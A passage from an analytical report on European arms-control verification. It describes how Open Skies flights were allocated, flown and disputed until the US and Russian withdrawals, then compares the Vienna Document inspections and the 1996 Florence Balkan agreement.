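States could not exchange an unused flight over Spain for one over Russia, because each quota applied to the territory being overflown. NATO allies also had little reason to fly over each other. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), a treaty under which NATO members flew over one another would be only symbolic. The total number of flights allowed by the treaty therefore greatly overstated how much useful observation it offered. The number of flights available over the few countries that others worried about was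 a better measure.

Sharing flights relieved some of the pressure. Two states could put their officials on one aircraft and plan the route together, and the Ukrainian figures in Annex A add up only if a shared flight counted as one of the flights the host had to accept. The members of the Western European Union (WEU) also agreed to give up some of the flights over Russia that they could have claimed, five in 2004 and four in 2005.

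### Groups that states could join and leave

The Open Skies Treaty allows states to form two kinds of group. In the looser kind, each member keeps its own passive quota, but the members can redistribute their active quotas among themselves for the current year. The WEU states formed such a group. For example, France could make a flight that Belgium didn't need, without waiting for the next annual review.

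A group could give most of its flights to its most capable member, so the treaty protects countries outside the group by letting them concentrate their own flights in a similar way. An outside country with two flights over one group member can make three if it gives up a flight over another member. A country that thinks a group is restricting its rights too much can raise the matter in the commission.

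In the closer kind of group, the members share one passive and one active quota. Russia and Belarus did this and had a joint quota of 42. A flight by another state over Russia, Belarus or both counted as one flight. This suited states that wanted to observe both countries, but Belarus was not guaranteed any flights of its own, and every foreign flight over Belarus left one fewer for Russia.

A separate article treats Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg for most purposes as a single state party, with six flights a year and one set of procedures. They can end the arrangement by notifying the other states parties. Earlier in the talks, NATO had suggested a general rule limiting such combinations to three members, none larger than 100,000 square kilometres. Dunay and colleagues read these limits as an attempt to stop the old alliances from reappearing as "combined parties".

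A CFE state could not easily change groups when its politics changed, whereas Open Skies states could form a group by agreeing among themselves and, if they did so after signing the treaty, giving all other parties six months' notice. A member could also leave with six months' notice, or the whole group could switch from one kind to the other. A state could obtain flights without joining a group, because the Open Skies commission included every party and dealt with each state's flights separately.

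Alliances still influenced the distribution of flights under these rules. NATO was not a group under the treaty, but its members' agreement not to fly over one another had more effect on the distribution than the WEU's formal group did. The negotiators could leave the blocs out of the text, but they could not oblige allies to spend money observing one another.

### One flight from notice to landing

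One year, on 16 March, a Russian Antonov An-30B landed at Melsbroek, the military airport in Brussels. According to Aviation Week's *Open Skies Over Benelux And Germany*, Benelux officials checked the crew's flight plan the next day and coordinated it with Belgian, Dutch and German air traffic control. The Antonov then flew over the Netherlands on its way to Ingolstadt in Germany.

For such a visit, the treaty requires Russia to notify the host and all the other parties at least 72 hours before the aircraft arrives. The notice must identify the crew and aircraft and give the approximate length of the flight. The host has 24 hours to acknowledge it and say whether it will provide its own aircraft. The host does not have to accept more than one observation flight at a time.

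When the Antonov lands, the host's officials check that the cameras are still covered, because nobody may take pictures on the way there. They can then inspect the aircraft and its sensors. The Russian crew hands over a mission plan with the exact route, which in the Benelux countries can be up to 945 kilometres long. The aircraft must fly directly from one point to the next, and it may not circle over a place or cross its own path more than once at the same point.

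The host has four hours to accept the visitors' flight plan or propose changes. It may object to a route for reasons such as bad weather, or suggest another time or altitude to avoid a hazard. But its changes must still let the visitors observe any point in the country. Soviet negotiators had wanted to close some areas for national security, but the final text does not allow it. During the trial years, aircraft flew over the White House, the launch sites at Cape Canaveral and Russian missile silos. One trial flight closed Frankfurt airport to other traffic for about an hour and a half.

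If the two sides cannot agree on the plan within eight hours, the visitors may go home without losing a flight from their quota. Otherwise they take off at least 24 hours after submitting the plan and must complete the flight within 96 hours of their scheduled arrival. Two monitors from the host country fly with them, along with an interpreter and one more monitor for each sensor control station. A small aircraft on a short route needs to carry only two monitors and the interpreter. Six Russian officials were aboard an American OC-135B that flew over Russia in February 2019, according to the BBC's *US-Russia surveillance flights treaty under threat*.

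The notice period gave a host more time to prepare than it had under CFE, where a team normally reached a site within nine hours of naming it. Dunay and colleagues acknowledge that a day was enough to move tanks into a shed. Hiding a new airfield or the layout of a base was much harder, so flights were better suited to checking things that could not move. A single flight could also cover several places and go where no state had declared anything.

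### What the sensors could see

The treaty permits four kinds of sensor and limits the detail that each can record:

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Conditions in which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 centimetres | Daylight, below the clouds |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | Daylight, below the clouds |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Day or night, but not through cloud |
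| Radar | 3 metres | Day or night, through cloud |

The treaty defines resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that a viewer can tell apart. Three months after the signing, the commission adopted a different measure for cameras, based on the width of one element of the picture, which made the limit of 30 centimetres equivalent to about 60 under the original definition. According to Dunay and colleagues, this is enough to tell a tank from a truck but usually not one model of tank from another. Before flying, the crew works out the lowest height at which each camera stays within the limit.

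This level of detail was a compromise between usefulness and secrecy. Western governments had asked for a much longer list of instruments, including devices for sampling the air. The Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar with a resolution of 10 metres. At the agreed resolution of 3 metres, radar can show ships and large buildings but can't reliably show a single vehicle. The infrared scanner, which states could not use freely until 2006, can detect which vehicles have recently been running.

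### Whose aircraft

Officials called a host's right to insist on supplying the aircraft the taxi option. Once the treaty is in full operation, a host that uses this option must provide a full set of sensors at the permitted resolution. The United States and other countries demanded this condition to stop hosts from offering them aircraft with poor cameras. Russia had fought for the taxi option but declined to use it on three early flights by Britain, France and the United States from an airfield near Moscow. The host also pays the operating costs of an aircraft it supplies, which may have made the option less attractive.

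Countries with no suitable aircraft could not rely on the taxi option, because they had no right to demand an aircraft from the host. They could hire a third country's aircraft or join another state's flight. Ten states jointly bought a set of cameras in a pod that fitted under their C-130 transport planes. Sharing the pod made scheduling harder, because technicians removed it after each mission and returned it to storage in Brussels. Most members left the arrangement in 2013, and only France and Canada used the pod after that.

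By 2020 only nine parties had approved aircraft with sensors, and one of them, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. The American OC-135B had a range of more than 6,000 kilometres, while the Swedish and Romanian aircraft had ranges of less than 3,000. Most flights over Siberia from the airport at Ulan-Ude therefore used the American aircraft, often with European or Canadian officials aboard. Smaller countries had a legal right to observe Siberia under their quotas, but they usually depended on American help to do it.

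### Images for every party

Within a week of leaving the host country, the observing state must send every other party a report that lists the route and the times when each sensor was working. Any party can then buy copies of the images, without needing an aircraft or an unused flight and without giving a reason. Portugal received no flights in the first distribution, but it had the same right to a picture of a Russian airfield as the country that took it.

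The rules for handling film protected this right. The crew could not transmit pictures during the flight, and officials from both sides sealed the film after removing it from the cameras. Each side could watch the other develop and copy the film. The host also received a copy, so it knew what the visitors had seen and could answer claims based on a doctored image.

For many parties, including several NATO members, these flights were the only independent means of collecting images from above (Bell, Richter and Zagorski 2020, *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty*). Russia benefited too. According to a note prepared for the Russian parliament before ratification, Open Skies would increase the country's total volume of information by 6 or 7 per cent and partly make up for the West's better technology.

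Under Open Skies, a state could collect images from every other state's flights, while CFE gave it no comparable right to other states' inspection reports. But the state that made the flight chose the route, so a government that bought every image of Russia might have none of the base next to its own border. Joining a shared flight gave it a chance to influence the route, so states kept competing for active quotas even though they could all buy the images.

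Governments could use the images and any copies only for the treaty's purposes, and they could not pass them to NATO or other international organisations. The Russian Foreign Ministry still saw an imbalance, noting that NATO countries did not fly over one another and any ally that flew over Russia could share its pictures with the rest. But Russia had the same right to request those pictures, and it could also photograph the allies itself.

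### The flights that took place

Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt of the Hamburg research institute IFSH compiled the flights from 2002 to 2019, using data from a source at NATO. They counted more than 1,500. Some of the totals and averages for particular countries come from other sources:

| Who flew | Over whom | Flights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties | Russia and Belarus | almost a third of more than 1,500 | Graef |
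| United States | Russia | 196 from 2002 to 2016 | BBC |
| Russia | United States | five or six a year on average | Russian Foreign Ministry |
| United States, in shared flights on European aircraft | Russia, Belarus and Ukraine | 89 from 2002 to 2019 | Graef |

The United States averaged about 13 flights a year, more than twice as many as Russia made in return. Even so, it always used less than half of its annual quota of 42, according to NukeWatch's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*, a reposted article on the Hamburg data. It could already fly over Russia more often than any other country could, and it had few other places to send its aircraft.

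Russia used its rights more fully. More than 87 per cent of the flights by Russia and Belarus were over Europe and Canada. If five or six flights a year over the United States made up the remaining 13 per cent or less, the two countries must have made around 40 flights a year, close to their full quota. Russia had more than twenty NATO members to observe, and Belarus, with which it shared its flights, was the only ally competing for the same places.

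About 94 per cent of all flights took place over European states, including Russia, and only a small share over North America, although the treaty's supporters in the 1990s had stressed that it opened an area from Vancouver to Vladivostok. For most members, the treaty was mainly an exchange of flights between Russia and the European members of NATO.

### How neutral states joined

Sweden, Switzerland and other neutral states tried to join the negotiations in early 1992, arguing that the reason for excluding them had disappeared with the Warsaw Pact. They did not become original parties, but for six months after the treaty took effect, any other state in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE, could apply to join and request a quota of a particular size. After that, the commission could admit any country that it judged able and willing to contribute.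 The smaller successor states of the Soviet Union could join without approval, but by 2004 only Georgia had completed the process.

Finland and Sweden applied to join the treaty in the first week of January 2002. Finland asked for a quota of five flights and Sweden for seven, and the commission accepted both within a month. Sweden became a party that August and Finland the following February. The CFE Treaty's two groups would have required them to choose between East and West. Open Skies did not, but both applied to join the WEU group, which would let them exchange flights with its members.

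Their entry did not change anyone else's passive quota, but it added two more governments that wanted flights over Russia, which is why the original members had kept three places free. A newcomer could request flights, up to the size of its own quota, over any party with places left. The other parties could also request flights over the newcomer.

The commission also approved applications from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Latvia, Lithuania, Croatia, Slovenia and Estonia in 2002 and 2003. Latvia and Bosnia each received a quota of four. Several of the new applicants had unresolved disputes with neighbours, and Dunay and colleagues hoped that mutual flights would ease relations between the Baltic states and Russia. The treaty eventually had 34 parties.

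Cyprus also applied, but Turkey does not recognise its government and vetoed the application. Turkey could do this because the commission worked by consensus. Every state that joined could also block later applicants, as well as the distribution of flights that the commission had to approve each year.

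## Open Skies disputes: the year without flights and the two withdrawals

In October 2017 Georgia refused to approve the distribution of flights for 2018 because it included a Russian flight over Georgia. The distribution needed the consent of all 34 parties, so none of them made a regular observation flight in 2018. The dispute had begun in 2010 over a ten-kilometre-wide strip of Russian territory.

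### Russia, Georgia and the ten-kilometre rule

An observation aircraft may not fly within ten kilometres of the border with a neighbouring state that is outside the treaty. Russia recognised the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent after the war of August 2008. It reasoned that both were now states outside the treaty, so the rule applied along its borders with them. The other parties still regarded the regions as part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in their view the rule did not apply.

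Georgia and Russia went on cooperating for a time. *A Status Neutral Approach for Georgia and Russia* (Frear 2017) notes that they flew over each other's territory in October 2009, with Britain taking part. *Treaty on Open Skies* (Grigalashvili 2018), a Georgian Institute of Politics paper, cites Georgian defence ministry data that list seven Russian flights over Georgia between 2003 and 2011, six of them shared with Britain.

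In May 2010 Russia rejected the route of a joint Romanian and American flight that would have passed close to Abkhazia. At the treaty's review conference a month later, the Russian delegate warned that his government would treat similar flight plans as deliberate provocation and might suspend the treaty, as it had suspended CFE (Spitzer 2011, *Open Skies in Turbulence*). Georgia spent two years trying to change Russia's position, then told the commission in April 2012 that it would admit no flight with Russian participants and make none over Russia.

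It is doubtful whether the treaty allowed Georgia to refuse Russian flights. Spitzer (2018) points out in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* that the treaty obliges every party to accept flights and has no provision for suspending that duty towards one member. Grigalashvili considers the refusal lawful because Russia had broken the treaty first. She cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state specially affected by a material breach suspend a treaty towards the state responsible. Georgia still accepted two to four flights a year from other parties.

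Several NATO states had done much the same to Russia under CFE in 2011, and the other CFE members kept inspecting one another. Under Open Skies, however, the parties had to jointly approve all flights every autumn, so a ban between two of them could affect the rest.

### One disputed flight, about a hundred lost

States negotiated the next year's flights each October in an informal working group chaired by Germany. The commission then adopted the flights as a single package, so Georgia could not reject one and accept the others. Russia had asked to fly over Georgia before. In 2016 it withdrew the request when Georgia objected, and the other flights went ahead, but in October 2017 neither government compromised.

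The parties made about 100 flights in 2017, according to Spitzer. Russia made 42 of them, and the United States made 16 over Russia and Belarus. If 2018 would otherwise have been similar, the dispute over one flight prevented about 100 flights. Crews stayed in practice with training flights. Two states could also agree on a voluntary flight outside the quotas, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States made such a flight over Ukraine on 6 December 2018.

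If the parties had applied the treaty's fallback to everyone, each state would have kept its 2017 flights, and Russia had none over Georgia that year. Neither Spitzer nor Grigalashvili explains why the parties did not use it. One reason may be that the fallback covers disagreement about one state's flights, whereas Georgia had withheld consent from the whole package.

In April 2018 Russia offered to lift the ten-kilometre restriction if Georgia accepted its flights. Some parties then began to blame Georgia. Marek Sobotka, a Polish military adviser, wrote in June that Georgia was still blocking the decision although Russia was ready to give way. But the day after the offer, the Russian Foreign Ministry had published a document defending the restriction as a correct use of the treaty. Grigalashvili thought that if Georgia approved the package, it would lose its right to keep Russian aircraft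 out, with no guarantee that Russia would lift the restriction.

She also argues that Russia did not need a flight of its own, because it could get the images from other countries' flights over Georgia. But NATO members chose the routes of most of those flights, and they had little reason to photograph what interested Moscow. Frear mentions the port of Poti, which Georgia had offered to NATO as a naval base.

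Frear had proposed a way to avoid the question of status. When Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012, it and Georgia agreed on customs monitoring at both ends of a trade corridor through Abkhazia. Their agreement defined the corridor by geographical coordinates without naming the region. He thought the OSCE could arrange observation flights similarly, using a third party's aircraft.

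The deadlock ended after Russia submitted its requests for 2019 on 28 September 2018 without a flight over Georgia. The commission approved the distribution on 22 October. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that a longer break would have undermined the treaty (Interfax 2018, *Distribution of quotas for 2019 observation flights does not remove problem*). It reserved the right to raise the matter again and told the other parties to remember what had happened to CFE. A Georgian outlet credited the outcome to international support for Georgia and expected Russia to renew its demand (Agenda.ge 2018, *Russia makes temporary concessions to Georgia in OSCE aerial surveillance programme*).

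American officials flew over Russia on 21 February 2019, their first routine mission there since 2017, and a Russian crew flew over the western United States in late March, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Georgia kept its ban, and at the end of 2020 the two governments had still not agreed on the ten-kilometre rule.

### Cyprus and the commission's agenda

Turkey's 2002 veto kept Cyprus out of the treaty but did not affect anyone's flights. The trouble came later, when the parties disagreed about whether Cyprus's application was still pending. At the first review conference, in 2005, Turkey refused to accept a final document that mentioned the application, and the conference ended without one. At the second, in 2010, nearly all the other parties signed a statement supporting Cyprus.

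In response, Turkey's foreign minister instructed his delegation to block, from January 2011, any commission agenda that listed the application. Greece insisted on listing it and cited each party's right under the treaty to place any issue on the agenda. Turkey replied that the commission had to adopt its agenda by consensus and that the veto had ended the application years before.

The commission could not hold a regular decision-making session for almost ten months. On 24 October 2011 it unexpectedly approved the flights for 2012. Spitzer still expected the dispute to delay other business, especially the approval of sensors for a new Russian aircraft. In his 2018 account, the commission took no decisions until July 2012, which seems to overlook the October agreement.

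In both disputes, the consensus rule gave a government far more leverage than its grievance required. Georgia wanted to keep Russian aircraft out of its own airspace, but it could do that only by stopping flights over Norway and Canada as well. A rule requiring consent only from the host and the visitor would have blocked just the disputed flight, but it would also have let any host refuse any visitor, which would remove the treaty's central obligation. It would have been safer to let undisputed flights go ahead while the parties argued about the rest. In the Cypriot case, the parties could have kept consensus for admitting members and adopted agendas by majority vote.

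Governments could also delay each other when a state introduced a new aircraft. Every delegation that attended the aircraft's certification had to sign before the state could use it for observation. In September 2018, at an airfield near Moscow, every delegation except the American one signed for two new Russian Tupolev aircraft. Eight days later the United States announced that it was ready to sign, but it did not publicly explain the delay.

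### The 500-kilometre limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarised part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish observation flight crossed it back and forth. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia said the flight had disrupted the region's limited airspace and its only international airport and had caused "serious financial costs". Russia then limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres and maintained that the treaty permitted this.

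The United States disagreed. The treaty sets a maximum flight distance for each airfield where observation flights start, and the Americans argued that a host could not add a lower limit for one region. In their compliance report, which the European Leadership Network (2020) quotes, they cited a 2004 commission decision and the annex that lists the maximum distances. They objected to the limit for all flights starting at Kubinka, the airfield near Moscow.

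A 500-kilometre route is long for a region of about 15,000 square kilometres. A single visit allows 33 kilometres of flight per thousand square kilometres, close to the 40 that Germany could have to accept in a year. Russia could therefore say that Kaliningrad remained unusually exposed. But if a host may shorten routes wherever flights are inconvenient, the treaty no longer guarantees any flight distance, and a host is likely to find flights inconvenient over the places its neighbours most want to see.

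The quotas had this weakness because they counted flights, so Russia could accept every flight it owed and still reduce what each one showed. Countries that wanted a fuller view of Kaliningrad had to use another of the 42 flights allowed over Russia and Belarus, for which they were already competing.

In September 2017 the United States announced restrictions of its own, starting in January 2018. According to Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, they included a limit on the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, where the Pacific Fleet is based, and an end to overnight accommodation for Russian crews at two air bases. The Arms Control Association also mentions restrictions over the missile interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska, and dates the American response to 2016. Washington said its measures complied with the treaty, though the Hawaii limit looks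 much like the one it was protesting. Russia retaliated by opening fewer airfields to American aircraft.

Domestic politics made it harder for the American government to back down. Its budget request for 2019 included $222 million for two new observation aircraft. Congress approved the programme in the summer of 2018 but barred spending on the aircraft and new sensors that year unless the government certified that it had imposed countermeasures on Russia. In April 2018, four years after Russia imposed the Kaliningrad limit, the State Department's public compliance report formally found Russia in violation for the first time. Earlier reports had only expressed serious concern.

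The practical dispute was easing by early 2020. In February Russia allowed a joint Estonian, Lithuanian and American flight to cover 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. Davis suggests Moscow may have wanted to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty. A newer complaint concerned Russia's refusal in 2019 to let a Canadian and American flight pass over a military exercise. Russia said the flight would have been unsafe and that the United States had turned down an alternative time.

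### The American withdrawal and the satellite argument

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty in six months. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The U.S. Department of Defense cited Russia's restrictions on flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad, and said that Russia used the treaty for propaganda and might use its own flights to choose military targets. The notice period ended on 22 November, after the presidential election but before the inauguration, so a new president could not cancel the withdrawal. Davis notes that the administration ignored conditions Congress had set for a withdrawal.

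Critics of the treaty had long argued that satellites made the flights unnecessary. Military and commercial satellites could often produce images at least as good as the treaty allowed, and they required neither the host's permission nor a day's warning. The two American observation aircraft dated from the 1960s, and technical failures had cut several missions short.

Supporters answered that a satellite follows a fixed orbit and its cameras cannot see through cloud, while an aircraft can fly a chosen route below the cloud. Spitzer adds that officials from both sides process the images together, which makes it hard to dismiss them as forgeries. Most parties also had little or no access to satellites. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* reports that during the year without flights, the Republican senator Bob Corker told a hearing that the United States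 could "live without that data", but that the gap hurt 32 other countries.

Corker's remark shows why the two sides did not address each other's arguments. The satellite argument was fairly strong for the United States alone, and the replies to it mostly concerned other countries. But those countries relied on American aircraft to reach Siberia, so the treaty depended heavily on the United States, the member that needed its images least.

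NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, blamed Russian restrictions for undermining the treaty. Ten NATO members, together with Finland and Sweden, said they shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the American withdrawal and would continue to apply the treaty. A group of 16 retired European commanders and ministers, including a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, warned that Russia could still observe American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia.

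The quota system worked well when the United States, the treaty's strongest member, left. On 5 October 2020, seven weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the remaining parties agreed on the flights for 2021, and Russia shifted the flights it would have made over the United States to Europe. Two years earlier, the parties had failed to reach agreement over a single request from Russia.

### Russia's demand about the images

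Russia's main objection concerned what would happen to the images. In July 2020 the deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that Russia would need "solid guarantees" from America's allies, according to Riddle, a website on Russian affairs. In November the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay in the treaty only if the remaining parties confirmed in writing that they would allow flights over all their territory, including American bases, and would not pass images of Russia to the United States.

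When the United States left the treaty, it lost its right to images of Russia and no longer had to accept Russian flights. But most of the countries that still collected such images were its NATO allies. If one of them gave Washington a copy, the United States would still get images of Russia, though Russia could no longer fly over the United States.

The treaty already restricted how governments could use the images, but inspectors could not check whether a government had copied a file for an ally. This hardly mattered while the United States was a party, since it was entitled to the same images. Sharing with every party had worked because each recipient also had to open its own territory. After the United States left, allies still in the treaty could pass it images undetected, even though it no longer had to allow flights over its own territory.

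It is less clear how much Russia stood to lose. If American satellites had made the flights unnecessary, Washington would have learned little from leaked images. Russia's complaint was therefore stronger on reciprocity than on secrecy. It had a better case for demanding access to American bases in Europe, because the forces there were the only American ones it could still photograph under the treaty.

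Russia gave the other parties little time to respond. On 11 December 2020 it sent the commission a proposal for new rules on data, which the commission was due to discuss on 25 January. But on 22 December it asked each government to accept the proposal in legally binding form before 1 January. Graef writes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that sixteen European parties refused on 30 December but offered to continue the discussion in the commission. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it was preparing to leave.

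Russia then waited for a decision from the new American president, Joe Biden, who had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate. Rejoining would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message", and on 27 May it informed Russia that the United States would stay out. Russia gave notice on 18 June and ceased to be a party on 18 December.

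In its parting statement, Russia blamed Washington and accused other members of putting "bloc discipline" before peace. *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Sokov, 2021) attributes Russia's decision to both political motives and the fear that American allies would share their data with Washington. Russia did fairly well under the quotas. It made 646 of the treaty's 1,580 flights and received 449, according to the *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). The collapse of trust between Russia and NATO explains Russia's exit better than any defect in how the parties shared out flights. Still, if the parties had agreed in 1992 on a rule for what happens to images when a member leaves, Russia would have lost one of its main arguments for leaving.

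### Thirty-two parties with little to observe

The two withdrawals reduced the area open to observation by about 80 per cent. In October 2021 the remaining parties tried to distribute the flights for 2022. Some applied to fly over Russia even though it was about to leave, but Russia declined, and the parties still had no agreement at the end of the year. Canada had made more than half its flights over Russia and Belarus, and Graef doubted that flights over friendly countries would be worth the cost to some members.

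The treaty still has 32 parties, according to OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so 28 of the 32 are now allies. If the allies still decline to fly over one another, they can observe only Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Unarmed observation aircraft cannot enter a war zone, which rules out much of Ukraine. Most of the flights the quotas allow have therefore lost their purpose, although the quotas remain in force.

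Belarus has stayed in the treaty but could not easily take part without Russia, which dissolved their joint group in June 2021. The group had relied on Russian aircraft, and all the airfields the treaty listed for the group's foreign visitors were in Russia. At the fifth review conference, in October 2025, a Belarusian diplomat said that Germany and Romania had refused even to discuss leasing his country an aircraft, the state news agency BelTA (2025) reported in *MFA: Belarus stays within Open Skies Treaty despite challenges*. He asked how Belarus could use its right to fly when NATO members had closed their airspace to it.

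Germany has done the most to keep the system running. It bought an Airbus A319 for observation flights, the first Open Skies aircraft of its type with an infrared sensor, and in 2021 the armed forces expected it to fly 20 missions a year (Fiorenza 2021). According to the German government's report to the Bundestag on arms control in 2025, Germany took part in twelve multinational observation and training flights that year and lent the aircraft to allies and partners. The commission met in April, July and October.

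## Two comparisons: the Vienna Document and the Balkan arms control agreement

The CFE groups divided inspections among their members, and a committee of all the Open Skies parties allocated the flights. The rules of two other European arrangements did not provide for groups of states. The Vienna Document lets the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) inspect one another, and each visit goes to whichever government asks first. The Florence agreement of 1996 applied CFE methods to armies that had just fought one another in the Balkans, and outsiders helped run the inspections.

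### Three inspections a year, first come, first served

The participating states adopted the Vienna Document in 1990, combining the Stockholm rules on exercises and inspections with a yearly exchange of military data. The document sets no ceilings on weapons, is only politically binding, and covers Europe as far as the Urals as well as Central Asia. According to *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, which are lower thresholds than those set at Stockholm.

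The Vienna Document provides for two kinds of visit. In an inspection, a team looks at military activity in an area. Every state must accept three inspections a year, whatever the size of its army, as under the Stockholm agreement. In an evaluation visit, a team checks what a state has reported about its forces. A state must accept roughly one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it lists. At CFE's permanent rate of 15 per cent, a state with 60 objects of verification would have had to accept nine inspections a year.

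The Vienna Document therefore has passive quotas but does not divide up the right to inspect. The Soviet Union had to accept three inspections a year. After it broke up, each of its fifteen successors, including Russia, had to accept three, for a total of 45. Before Mongolia joined, the OSCE had 56 members, and the 54 with territory in the zone had to accept up to 162 inspections a year in total. Governments made an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*. The OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres* gives a combined figure of around 150 a year under the document's 1999 edition.

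As with Open Skies, the spare places were in countries that few governments wanted to visit. The American mission to the OSCE described a "quota race" for places in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Georgia in a July 2008 diplomatic cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). Russia complained that governments were sending their requests too early, particularly to hosts whose quotas usually ran out in the first part of the year.

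The race left almost no inspections for later in the year. According to a 2010 OSCE article, after the "usual run on inspections" in the first weeks, other states had no further chance to observe military activity that year, because exercises were rarely large enough to oblige the host to invite observers. Germany pointed out that armies were more active from April onwards, when the weather improved. States were therefore using up the inspections when there was least to see. A government that had received three teams by February could move troops in August knowing that nobody could demand another inspection. The deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small to require observers, according to the same article.

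The 55 governments did not all act separately in this race. In December 2007 the NATO allies coordinated their Vienna Document inspections in the same committee that shared out their CFE inspections, as WikiLeaks' *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007) records. When the heads of all the national verification agencies met in Vienna the following March, they discussed the race but did not try to coordinate their schedules. The Vienna Document therefore shows what happened when one alliance had a timetable and the membership as a whole did not, rather than how states behave without blocs.

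### Attempts to slow the race

In 2008 Germany proposed starting the inspection year in April and dividing it into three parts, each with its own small quota. With three inspections, each part would have had one. The United States called the plan too complicated and said it didn't address the real cause, which was that too many governments wanted to inspect a few countries. It preferred mutual restraint and extra inspections agreed between neighbours or pairs of states. Germany withdrew the proposal after wide criticism.

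The American diagnosis was correct, since dozens of governments would have competed for one inspection slot every four months. But the German plan would have kept an inspection available in the summer and autumn. Because the document was meant to give early warning, this mattered more than which government did the inspecting.

Russia also wanted a formal decision to stop early requests. Other delegations resisted because they thought it would mean reopening the document, and the only result was a statement from the chair urging governments to respect the timetable for requests. Russia then proposed limiting each inspection to 25,000 square kilometres, which the United States opposed. The limit would have reduced what each inspection could cover without changing the number of inspections, much as Russia's 500-kilometre limit later did for flights over Kaliningrad.

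Others tried to increase the number of visits. Another American cable on Scoop, from March 2009, reports that Norway asked for a higher quota of evaluation visits and Denmark for larger teams. Their number had fallen sharply because armies had shrunk while the rate stayed at one visit per 60 units. The 2010 OSCE article recommended raising both quotas, spreading the visits over the year and letting teams split in two.

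The members last reissued the document in 2011, after an 11-year deadlock. According to the OSCE, the new edition made some inspection procedures easier, but the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* still gives the limit as three inspections a year. Four smaller amendments followed in 2012 and 2013, and then revision stopped. NATO wanted a stronger document that would make Russian exercises more visible, but Shakirov explains that Russia refused to discuss it separately from its wider dispute with the alliance. In 2020, 43 states called for an update. According to the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2021), the members met for 50 minutes on 20 October 2021 to discuss reissuing the document.

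### Ukraine, from 2014 to 2026

By the end of October 2014, in the first year of the conflict in Ukraine, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification activities there. Only 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in the five activities in Russia. The quotas do not explain the difference. Ukraine owed three inspections, and it would have owed the other 16 activities as evaluation visits only if it had more than 900 units. The whole eastern CFE group had declared just 1,240 or so objects in 1995. Ukraine must have accepted most of the visits voluntarily. In March it had also become the first state to use a clause that lets a government invite others to dispel concerns about military activity.

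The invitation was of little use in Crimea, where it mattered most. According to Shakirov, the military representatives who came, with an official from the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, tried several times to enter, but unidentified armed men kept them out. He quotes the analyst Johan Engvall, who called the document a "fair-weather" tool that depended on trust and was too weak for a severe crisis. The criticism is fair for Crimea, but it applies equally to CFE, whose inspectors could not enter Transnistria or Nagorno-Karabakh either.

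As Russia assembled forces near Ukraine in April 2021, and again that December, many states tried to use the Vienna Document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity, which is available even when no inspections are left. Russia ignored a Ukrainian request in 2021, saying it was "not obliged" to explain, according to the news site Mamul.am. Early in 2022, just after the new year's quota became available, Russia announced that it would accept no more inspections or evaluation visits because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The members held an emergency meeting on 15 February, nine days before the full-scale invasion.

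In 2023 Russia refused to implement the Vienna Document altogether. Fifty states still supplied their military data that year, so most of the exchange continued without Russia, the country others had most wanted to inspect. Graef (2025) proposes that the OSCE prepare for ceasefire monitoring and reconsider its rules on exercises as part of the diplomacy to end the war. But on 6 December 2026 Russia's arms control envoy, Yulia Zhdanova, questioned whether the OSCE should take part in any future arms control, including verification, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

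### Former enemies in the Balkans

The Dayton peace agreement, which ended the Bosnian War in 1995, required the parties to negotiate limits on their weapons. According to Konstanty and Schreiber (2006), the talks, chaired by the OSCE, took more than five months. They ended with the Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control, signed in Florence on 14 June 1996. Ambassador Eide wrote in a letter about the talks, reproduced in Manz (1996), that the parties had used CFE as their starting point.

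The five parties were the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the two entities within Bosnia. The entities had been on opposite sides in the war and kept separate armies. Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, lists their original ceilings:

| Weapon | Yugoslavia | Croatia | Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina | Republika Srpska |
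|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,025 | 410 | 273 | 137 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 850 | 340 | 227 | 113 |
| Artillery | 3,750 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Combat aircraft | 155 | 62 | 41 | 21 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 21 | 14 | 7 |

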